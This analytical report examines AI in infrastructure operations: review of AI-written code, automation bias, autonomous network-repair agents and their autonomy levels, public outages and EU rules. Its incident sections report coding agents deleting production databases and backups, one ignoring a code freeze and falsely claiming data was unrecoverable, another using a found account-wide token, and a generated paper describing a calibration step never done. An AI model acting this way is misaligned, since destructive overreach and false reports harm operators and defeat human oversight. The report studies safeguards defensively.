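Respondents did not want AI to change anything in production without a person's approval. One wrote that AI should get no permissions "to do anything but read and alert". Another doubted that an agent would know enough of a system's history to make the right decision. Respondents also feared that reviewers could end up approving changes without examining them, and they wanted each recommendation to come with evidence they could check.

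They also opposed autonomous rollbacks, although some automatic rollbacks are common practice. Microsoft's own database service, for example, removes a harmful index without human approval. Engineers could reasonably accept this and still oppose rollbacks by an AI agent, because the database service follows a fixed rule and reverses only its own change, while an agent in an incident would have to decide which of many changes to reverse.

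The survey is better evidence of why engineers hold these views than of how many hold them. Choudhuri and colleagues asked directly what developers would not delegate, which invites objections, and they don't count how many of the 101 insisted on human approval. Only 15% of the 8,000 developers invited responded. The answers also predate the current models. The researchers expect these limits on delegation to last anyway, because developers set them even for tasks they thought AI could plausibly do. Their reasons had more to do with who is accountable when something breaks than with AI's ability.

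Reliability engineers already report some benefit from AI. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026*, 49% of respondents said that AI adoption had reduced toil (repetitive manual work). According to Business Wire, the survey received 418 responses in July and August 2025, 68% of them from North America. Catchpoint belongs to LogicMonitor, which sells monitoring software. The 49% figure reflects respondents' impressions rather than measured hours saved. This finding is compatible with the Microsoft answers, since a tool that can only read logs may still save a lot of manual work.

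### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal after ten months. By then, it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

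The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

These percentages hide an increase in the total amount of review. Suppose the company started with 1,000 pull requests a month (an invented figure):

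| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approved by a person, without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

The usual signs of quality problems changed little. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

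A steady merge rate is weak evidence of review quality, because a careless reviewer merges almost everything. Revert rates, like ECO's, don't count slowdowns that nobody notices, and both measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

Approvals without comments are as hard to interpret here as they were for ECO, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the faults. When people did review AI-authored changes, they wrote about 9% more comments than on other changes of similar size, and the changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. These reviewers don't seem to have been indifferent, although the company later began to approve some changes automatically.

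### Who escapes review in open source

Open-source projects show a different pattern. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster, on average, than humans' pull requests, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got these changes approved faster than core members did, though cautious maintainers would want the reverse.

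*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that how much code a contributor produces affects human review more than whether AI wrote it. The paper covers 2,135 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive contributors probably caused it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

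Having AI review the extra changes hasn't removed the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates difficulties with the volume of code. Its interviews suggest that developers adopt AI review because they already have too much to read. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The experts found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time.

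Reviewers can still judge changes critically when machines write much of the code. Google's reviewers rejected thousands of ECO's changes, for example. But those changes were only a few lines long and followed known patterns, which makes them much easier to judge than a new compaction policy.

### Spotting a wrong check

Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured more directly how well people catch mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, they tested 86 Python programmers using planted mistakes. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. Evaluators can use assertions to decide whether an optimised program is correct, so a mistake in one can mislead the whole search.

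Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. One function returns the values that two lists have in common, without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The wrong assertion for this function doesn't remove repeats from the first list, so it requires two 1s and fails when the function returns the right answer.

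Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both, so it didn't help identify their mistakes. A follow-up study, in which ten developers described their thinking aloud, suggests one reason. The developers often compared each part of an assertion with the function's documentation, and a wrong assertion can match the documentation's wording without matching its meaning.

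Suppose that reviewers did equally well on 100 optimisations, 10 of them faulty. They would reject about 5 of the faulty ones and 23 of the 90 good ones. About 72 would go ahead, and 5 of those, or 7%, would be faulty. Review would lower the fault rate only from 10% to 7%, while blocking about a quarter of the good changes. A second reviewer would catch a smaller share of the remaining faults, because a fault that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see as well.

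Code owners would probably do better than the participants, who judged unfamiliar functions in an online survey. Owners know the code, can run it and have automated tests to help them. However, the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Each participant saw most of the assertions with a written explanation and the rest without one. Overall, explanations didn't improve accuracy. Kaufman and Murali deliberately made some of the explanations inaccurate by omitting a condition, adding one, or doing both. These reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate explanations. For example, if accuracy were 65% with accurate explanations, it would fall to about 52% with inaccurate ones. Inaccurate explanations also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from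 3.99 with no explanation.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises similar findings from experiments on other AI advice, in which explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. A fluent explanation can make bad advice look well considered, and checking an explanation takes more effort than reading it.

More detailed explanations don't always produce more agreement with an AI's recommendations. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people real code changes, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants saw the recommendation alone, with review comments, or with review comments, highlighted code and detailed notes. They gave the most detailed version the highest trust rating, 3.99 out of 5, but agreed most often,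 89% of the time, with the version that added only review comments. They trusted and agreed with the recommendation least when it appeared alone.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have prompted people to question the advice. That would be a good result if they questioned bad advice and followed good advice, but agreement alone doesn't show whether they did. To learn whether explanations help, an operator should count the faulty changes that reviewers catch with and without them, since a trust questionnaire doesn't measure this.

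The most useful explanations are probably those that a reviewer can test. "This change improves memory efficiency" gives a reviewer little to check, while a profiler can be used to test both claims in "This loop runs a million times a day, and the change removes one memory allocation from each run". Asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the AI's can also help. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* summarises experiments in which making people engage with the task first reduced over-reliance but took more effort. A team with a doubled review load could probably do this only for its riskiest changes.

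### Automation bias and lost practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when there are signs it is wrong. It can weaken several safeguards at once. In a hypothetical case in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), an AI tool links a code change to the wrong problem report, and the programmer accepts the link without checking. Another tool then writes a misleading summary based on that report, and a third picks a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

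We have little direct evidence of how strong automation bias is among engineers who approve infrastructure changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes its evidence about this bias under time pressure from pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code. Kaufman and Murali's results show that people miss errors, but their experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it doesn't show that people miss more errors when a machine wrote the assertions.

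Automation can also weaken operators' skills over time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people learn to control a plant by controlling it, and automation removes that practice. They then have to intervene in unusual conditions, which demand the most skill.

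Engineers get less practice at taking over from automation as it improves. If a controller needs a person to take over once a year and 12 engineers share the on-call work equally, each can expect to do it once in 12 years. With a better controller that fails half as often, that becomes once in 24 years, and most engineers who have to take over will be doing it for the first time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that Bainbridge's evidence predates modern AI and that applying it to code review is an analogy. The evidence fits live controllers better. If Autopilot, which sets memory limits at Google, failed during a busy week, engineers who had not set a limit for years would have to set many at once. Reviewers get some practice because they still read code, but they may not get much if they approve changes without comment.

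Practice drills are the usual remedy. An operator can switch a controller off at a quiet time and have engineers run the system by hand, which also tests whether the manual controls still work. Some companies also deliberately cause small failures in production, a method called chaos engineering. According to Catchpoint, only 17% of organisations regularly run these or similar resilience tests in production.

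### Explanations during an outage

Engineers use "explainable" to describe several different things. Suppose that an online shop's payment service fails at 3 a.m. because its programs keep running out of memory, and an AI controller sets their memory limits. The engineer on call could have four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Question it answers | What the engineer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
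| Readable code | What will the program do with these inputs? | Whether the rule is a good one |
| An account of one decision | Why did the controller lower this limit at 2:40? | What it will do next, in different conditions |
| A simplified model of the controller | What does the controller usually do when demand rises? | Whether this case is an exception |
| A log of changes and reasons | What changed before the failure, and why? | Whether the change caused the failure |

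The log is probably the most useful at first. If it shows that someone released a new version of the controller at 2:30, the engineer can restore the old version before understanding the fault. In the Microsoft survey, 19.5% of the 353 developers who answered about software development wanted a tool to do this kind of search, by collecting the relevant logs and identifying the change most likely to have caused a failure. Of the 223 who answered about design, 19.7% wanted a record that could explain past decisions and link to the original documents.

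An explanation of a single decision helps an engineer tell whether the controller or its data is at fault. If the controller lowered the limit because a sensor reported no memory use, the engineer should fix the sensor. Knowing only that the controller expected lower demand would help less. Virtual-DBA's consultants had a similar problem with Microsoft's index report, which showed that a query had slowed down but not which one.

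Some controllers use neural networks, which consist mostly of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading. Researchers can train a simpler model to imitate the controller. Metis (2020) and Trustee (2022), two tools for computer networks, do this with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions such as "Is memory use above 80%?" An engineer can read a tree and notice, for example, that the controller relies on the time of day when it should rely on demand.

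The tree only approximates the controller, though. If it matches 95% of the choices of a controller that makes 288 a day, it will get about 14 a day wrong. Those errors may well be concentrated in rare conditions, where the tree had few examples to learn from and where outages often happen. The tree is therefore more useful for examining a controller before release than for diagnosing a failure.

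### Reasons written afterwards

A log is a reliable record of what changed if the release system writes it automatically. The stated reason for a change calls for more caution. An evolutionary search keeps a program because it scored well, so a person or a language model has to add any deeper reason afterwards.

*ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves an algorithm using only its score, then has a language model write a scientific paper explaining why the algorithm works. One of its algorithms corrects errors in quantum computers by multiplying certain weights by fixed numbers, such as 1.5 and 1.2. The generated paper gives physical reasons for these adjustments. It also reports that the numbers were chosen by varying each one on a separate set of data, but Zhao and colleagues describe no such step and credit the evolutionary search with finding them.

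The physical reasons may still be right, and the researchers report that all the paper's references were real. But an engineer who relied on a similar account during an outage might look for calibration data that never existed. An operator can avoid this by keeping the factual record (the parent program, the edit, the test results and the person who approved it) separate from any explanation a model writes later.

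### Is Google's scheduling rule a black box?

Google DeepMind disagrees with Zhao and colleagues about whether AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Borg is understandable. Google DeepMind preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could interpret and debug it. Zhao and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling a "black-box" improvement and contrast it with their own system's "human-interpretable" results. They do not analyse the rule, and they have an interest in the contrast because interpretability is one of their system's selling points.

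Google DeepMind is right that "black box" is a poor description of a formula a few lines long. Engineers debugging a strange placement can work out the formula's scores by hand, which they couldn't do with a neural network.

But Zhao and colleagues' criticism has some force if it means that nobody has explained why the formula saves capacity. If two machines would be equally balanced after taking a job, it ranks the one with more room higher. Best fit, a well-known packing rule, does the opposite, filling the tightest space first to keep large spaces free. Both rules are easy to read, but reading them doesn't show which will waste less of Google's fleet. Perhaps later jobs can correct an imbalance more easily when every machine has room left, but the formula alone can't confirm this.

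To find out why a rule works, engineers could remove one term at a time and rerun the simulator to see how much each contributes. They could also write down what they expect to happen when the mix of jobs changes, then change it and check whether they were right, because someone who understands why a rule works should be able to predict when it will stop working.

Researchers have also studied evolved rules on a simpler problem, online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the aim is to fit them into as few containers as possible. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved short rules for choosing a container, and its developers said such programs tend to be interpretable. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) re-examines that claim and notes that the evolved rules fail to generalise when the problem's parameters change.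 *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tests five evolved rules on a large and varied set of packing problems to find where each does well or badly.

Google's engineers would learn more from a similar map for the Borg rule than they do from the formula. If Google bought new machines with twice as much memory per processor, the engineers could still use the formula to work out exactly where each job would go, but they would need new simulations and then a canary release to learn whether the rule still saved 0.7%.

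## Live operations: delegated repairs and recorded failures

Developers in Microsoft's 2025 survey did not want AI to change anything in production without a person's approval, but Microsoft's cloud networking group has let AI agents carry out some repairs without that approval. These repairs are relevant to optimisation because an agent that restarts a faulty router needs much the same access as an optimiser that changes the router's settings, and it can do the same damage. Repairs are also well documented, because operators log when each incident began and ended and investigate the worst ones.

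### How an agent repairs a network

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Its engineers had 847 runbooks (written procedures for known faults) and had partly automated about 60% of them. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) explains how language-model agents can take over this kind of work.

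The agents follow playbooks, which are runbooks that a machine can carry out. A playbook lists the conditions under which it applies, the steps, the points where the agent must choose between steps, and the checks that show whether the repair worked. Because experienced engineers often can't explain how they diagnose a fault, the system records the commands they run and the decisions they make in similar incidents, extracts the pattern, and tests the resulting playbook against past incidents.

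Suppose that one link on a network switch starts to corrupt data (an invented example). The repair would go roughly as follows:

1. An intake agent classifies the fault, looks up the switch's recent history, and checks whether agents may repair faults of this kind.
2. A planning agent identifies the likely cause and picks a playbook, which moves traffic off the link, restarts it and moves the traffic back. The plan specifies what counts as success and when to give up.
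3. Fixed safety rules check the plan. They block it if the traffic has no other route, if work on a neighbouring switch could make things worse, or if a mistake would affect too many customers.
4. An execution agent saves the current settings and carries out the steps one at a time.
5. A verification agent tests the link, watches it for a set period, and restores the saved settings if the errors return.

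A language model can give different answers to the same question, so critical decisions also require several separate runs to agree. Those runs may all make the same mistake, so the fixed rules are probably the stronger protection.

Limits on how much one action can affect would be useful even without AI. In February 2017, an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed an established playbook to remove a few servers from a storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one mistyped input removed many more servers than intended. The playbook was sound, but nothing stopped the employee from removing too many servers.

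Malik's system calls an on-call engineer if an agent's confidence in its diagnosis falls below a threshold, if the incident looks unlike earlier ones, if an agent doesn't respond in time, or if the repair would affect too much of the network. The engineer then receives the evidence and some suggested actions.

A confidence threshold works only if the agents' confidence matches their accuracy. If they are right in only 80% of the cases where they report 95% confidence, one in five of the diagnoses that pass a 95% threshold will be wrong. Malik publishes neither the thresholds nor a comparison of the agents' confidence with their accuracy.

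### How agents gain and lose authority

Each category of incident has its own level of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest an action for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Carry out an action after a person approves it |
| 2 | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
| 3 | Act alone in approved categories, without a person's involvement |
| 4 | Also revise its own procedures, based on how they turned out |

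At levels 2 to 4, the agent acts alone within guardrails. Only level 4 resembles autonomous optimisation, because the agent revises its playbook as well as following it. Past performance is also a weaker guide at level 4, since a revised playbook has no track record. Malik reports no separate results for this level.

To move up a level, the agent must do well for a minimum period on five measures: successful repairs, repair time, unnecessary or wrong actions, rollbacks, and how often people override it. The override rate is the least reliable, because it also falls when people stop checking.

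Agents can lose authority automatically. If too many repairs in one category fail within a set time, the agents drop to a lower level of authority for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. This seems sensible, because one bad playbook needn't stop the others, and the agents' authority can be reduced without waiting for people to decide.

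Microsoft's network took about 18 months to reach this stage. Engineers spent three months standardising their existing rules, four introducing AI advice, five widening the agents' authority, and six adding more kinds of incident. During the advice stage, 94% of recommendations were accurate, but managers still wanted extensive demonstrations before they let agents act alone. Malik complains that organisations fixate on the worst thing an AI could do, but managers had some reason for caution, because at 94% accuracy 60 in every 1,000 repairs would be wrong if nothing else caught them.

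Malik advises starting with boring problems, which are frequent and simple. They provide plenty of data, and mistakes do little harm while engineers are learning how far to trust the agents. This is good advice for operators, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

### From 10.2 hours to 5 minutes

The two papers almost certainly describe the same system, so they count as one piece of evidence. They have the same author, and *From Reactive to Autonomous* refers readers to the other paper for the architecture behind its results. The architecture paper reports that agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults, while *From Reactive to Autonomous* gives a more precise figure, 96.6% of "qualified" incidents.

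Malik reports that average repair time fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes, a 122-fold improvement. The 10.2 hours is the earlier average for common kinds of incident, and the 5 minutes covers only incidents that agents resolved alone. If those were easier than the average common incident, people would also have fixed them in less than 10.2 hours. Suppose that a network has 1,000 incidents and agents take over the simple ones (all invented numbers):

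| | Number | Average repair time before | Average repair time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple incidents | 600 | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Difficult incidents | 400 | 22.5 hours | 22.5 hours |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 10.2 hours | about 9 hours |

The simple incidents improved 24-fold and the average for all incidents fell by only 11%, but an operator could claim a 122-fold improvement here too by comparing the 5 minutes with the 10.2 hours. Microsoft's selection effect may be much smaller, because its baseline already leaves out uncommon incidents. A fair test would compare the same categories of incident before and after.

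The 5-minute average also leaves out incidents that agents tried and failed to resolve. If people took 10.2 hours to resolve each of the remaining 3.4% of qualified incidents, the average for all qualified incidents would be about 26 minutes, which would still be an excellent result.

The 96.6% is harder to use because Malik doesn't report how many incidents qualify. If a third of the 3,000 daily incidents qualified, agents would resolve 966 and people would still handle 2,034. The number of qualifying categories grew from 12 to 47 in six months, but a category could contain one incident a month or hundreds a day. Malik also reports that the system freed 40% of on-call engineering time. This is probably the most informative figure for an operator deciding whether to build something similar, though Malik doesn't explain how it was measured.

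Agents caused no incidents in the two most serious classes during the deployment. Suppose they resolved 1,000 incidents a day for six months, or about 180,000 in total. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe incidents could still be as high as one in 60,000 repairs, or about six a year. It could be higher if repairs that use the same playbook share a flaw.

Malik does report less serious mistakes. Agents made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. At 1,000 repairs a day, that could still mean dozens of unnecessary changes daily that the limits and rollbacks have to keep harmless. Malik doesn't describe any of these mistakes in detail, so the papers do little to help an engineer understand how such a system fails.

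### Five public failures

Reports of individual failures can supply that detail. A good one shows what the software or agent was allowed to do, which check was missing, and how people stopped the damage. None of these five involved a machine looking for faster code or better settings:

| Failure | What was acting | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Software that directs traffic to a database service | None |
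| AWS, December 2025 | Kiro, a coding agent | Agent fixing a problem |
| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | Engineers | Wrong advice in one of several outages |
| Replit, July 2025 | A coding agent | Agent building an app |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A coding agent | Agent doing routine development work |

The closest published failures of optimisation are much smaller, such as the ECO change that built unnecessary handlers at Google and the index that doubled the resources needed to write to an Azure database. But an optimiser with permission to change production could fail in any of the ways these agents did.

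### An empty address at AWS

Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should answer every alert and page a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, describes this as automating a control system with the most complex software people have ever built. The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how badly even a much simpler automatic controller can fail.

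Programs find each other through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software updates constantly as machines fail or AWS adds capacity. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for sharing traffic among load balancers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans and delete old ones.

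The failure needed an unlucky sequence of events. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts to apply it to a list of addresses. It runs unusually slowly.
2. The Planner writes more plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 110 to every address.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 110 with plan 100, relying on a check that is now out of date.
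4. Enactor B cleans up old plans and deletes plan 100, which is in use again.
5. The main address now leads nowhere, and the inconsistent records stop every Enactor from applying a new plan.

The missing safeguard was a second check at the moment of writing. A rule against deleting a plan in use, or against leaving an address empty, would probably also have prevented the outage. The automation couldn't repair the fault itself, so people had to:

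| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main address becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages AWS's servers |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off the automatic removal of load-balancing capacity that fails health checks |
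| 1:50 pm | Customers can launch new virtual machines normally |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers turn the automatic removal back on |

Restoring DNS took less than three hours, but the disruption continued for almost twelve more. While DynamoDB was down, AWS's server-management system lost the leases it needed to start new virtual machines on many servers. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the requests timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so its engineers had to work one out during the outage.

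Other automatic repairs then made things worse. A health checker tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines kept failing and passing. The system kept removing capacity that customers needed until engineers overrode it. In Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. No replacements were available, so the affected databases stayed unusable during the wait.

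A similar problem contributed to a roughly 24-hour Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* reports that healthy servers failed automatic checks and their work moved to other servers, which then struggled too. Microsoft said no AI agent had caused the outage.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault and add protections before restarting them. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health checker could remove and to test recovery of the server-management system. This last change may be the most widely useful because it covers recovery as well as performance under load.

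Operators also need to be careful when restoring an agent's authority after an outage. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns that an agent might repeat an unfinished task when its connection returns. If a purchasing agent sent an order just before the Microsoft outage and never received a reply, retrying could duplicate the order. The council in Hamilton, New Zealand, avoided this sort of problem by keeping its online services closed over the weekend and reopening them one at a time after checks. An operator could similarly restart agents in read-only mode and keep them there until a person has confirmed which tasks finished.

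### Two accounts of Kiro

In December 2025, AWS had a smaller outage that affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the incident blamed an AI agent, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the article appeared:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
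|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's misconfigured access |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | One system used by customers | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries |
| Another outage involving AI | Yes, according to several employees | No second event affected AWS |

The two accounts of the cause are compatible. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Those permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why deletion seemed a good way to fix the problem. Amazon's public statement doesn't dispute that Kiro made that choice.

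Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with those permissions could have done the same thing. An engineer might have been less likely to do it, but one case is not enough to tell. For anyone designing safeguards, the permissions matter more than the agent's judgement because they are easier to fix.

The dispute over a second outage may be partly about wording. Amazon told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. There were evidently two incidents, but perhaps customers could notice only one. AWS never published its internal report on the December outage, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes, so outsiders can't reconstruct a timeline as they can for October.

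Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them. They also said that the engineers in both cases had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, so an agent acting in an engineer's name now faces the same restriction as the engineer. A narrower remedy would be to give the agent its own account, without permission to delete anything.

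### Approval rules after Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's online shop had a run of outages in early March 2026. NDTV describes two of them, citing internal documents reported by Business Insider. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost 120,000 orders, partly because of its AI assistant, Q. On 5 March, somebody released a change without going through the formal approval process, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

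Amazon says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the outage of 2 March. If so, the outage that lost about 50 times as many orders did not involve AI, by Amazon's account.

The tool in this case could only give advice, which is the lowest degree of authority. The engineer still had to recognise that the advice was wrong, and automation bias makes that harder. Showing the wiki page and the date of its last update beside the advice might have helped.

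Accounts of what Amazon changed differ. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of recent incidents. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve such changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

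NDTV describes a broader change, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers who change these systems must document the change, get two people to review it and pass automatic reliability checks. These rules also cover changes written by people, so they could be consistent with Amazon's denial. A general rule fits the evidence better than one aimed at AI, because the largest outage came from skipping an approval step. But the reviews take a lot of time, which is presumably why Amazon limited the reset to 90 days and its most important systems.

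### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction not to change anything, but the agent deleted the app's production database. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, tests and the live app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent could therefore reach live data while working on a development version, and the code freeze was only a written instruction.

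The agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, as he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. An agent's claim about whether data can be recovered is therefore worth testing, ideally before an emergency. The app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that it also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses a separate one. Separating the databases is a much stronger safeguard than a code freeze, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

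A more damaging case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which sells booking and payment software to car-rental companies and kept its data with the cloud company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups with one command. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

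The agent had found an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) on a developer's machine. Railway (2026) describes the token as long-lived and covering the whole account. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting data, and it stored the backups on the same volume (a virtual disk) as the database.

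Railway already had a safeguard that could have helped. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that automatic scripts relied on the system carrying out every authorised request. That is reasonable for a script an engineer has written and tested, but an agent may compose a request nobody has seen before.

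Railway knew about the difference, because its documentation warned that these deletions were permanent. Less than two weeks before the PocketOS case, another customer had lost a volume in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website.

Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data and extended its 48-hour deletion delay to requests from programs. The delay makes deletions reversible for two days without requiring anyone to approve them, so it slows legitimate work very little. PocketOS could also have limited the damage by keeping a backup with another company and giving developers tokens that worked only on test systems.

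### How often do agents fail?

These reports explain how particular failures happened, but they can't show how often agents fail. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, Amazon would have to count the changes made with and without AI and the failures in each group.

Suppose that agents made 10,000 production changes in a year and caused 5 outages, while people made 100,000 and caused 40 (invented numbers). People caused eight times as many outages, but their failure rate was lower, at one in 2,500 changes compared with one in 2,000 for agents. Even comparing these rates could be misleading if agents made mostly simple changes.

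Collections of published cases don't solve the problem. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI, drew its Kiro entry from press coverage and Amazon's reply. A case therefore tends to enter the record only if somebody talks to a journalist or posts about it. A dramatic deletion by an agent may attract dozens of articles when a similar mistake by an engineer would attract none. Companies also have good reasons to keep small failures private. AWS's list of public post-event summaries has only seven entries from August 2019 to October 2025.

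Malik's papers have a different gap. They include a success rate but no description of the failures or count of the repairs the agents attempted. Operators could fill both gaps by publishing the number of actions agents took at each level of authority and the number that people had to reverse. Malik's system already logs every action and its outcome, so Microsoft could presumably calculate these figures for its network.

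## What law and official guidance require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act will impose few requirements on most systems that optimise infrastructure, because its strictest rules for infrastructure cover only safety components. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027. Many operators must also follow older cybersecurity and electricity rules, which cover software changes no matter who or what wrote them. In the United States, official documents about AI in infrastructure are mostly advisory.

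### Which optimisers count as high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III of the Act lists AI as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a member state must have formally identified the operator as a critical entity. These entities can include providers of cloud computing, data centres and content delivery networks. An operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers that it has been identified, so outsiders may not know whether the rules apply.

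The EU redefined "safety component" in July 2026. The new definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, and any component, whatever its purpose, whose failure would endanger them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

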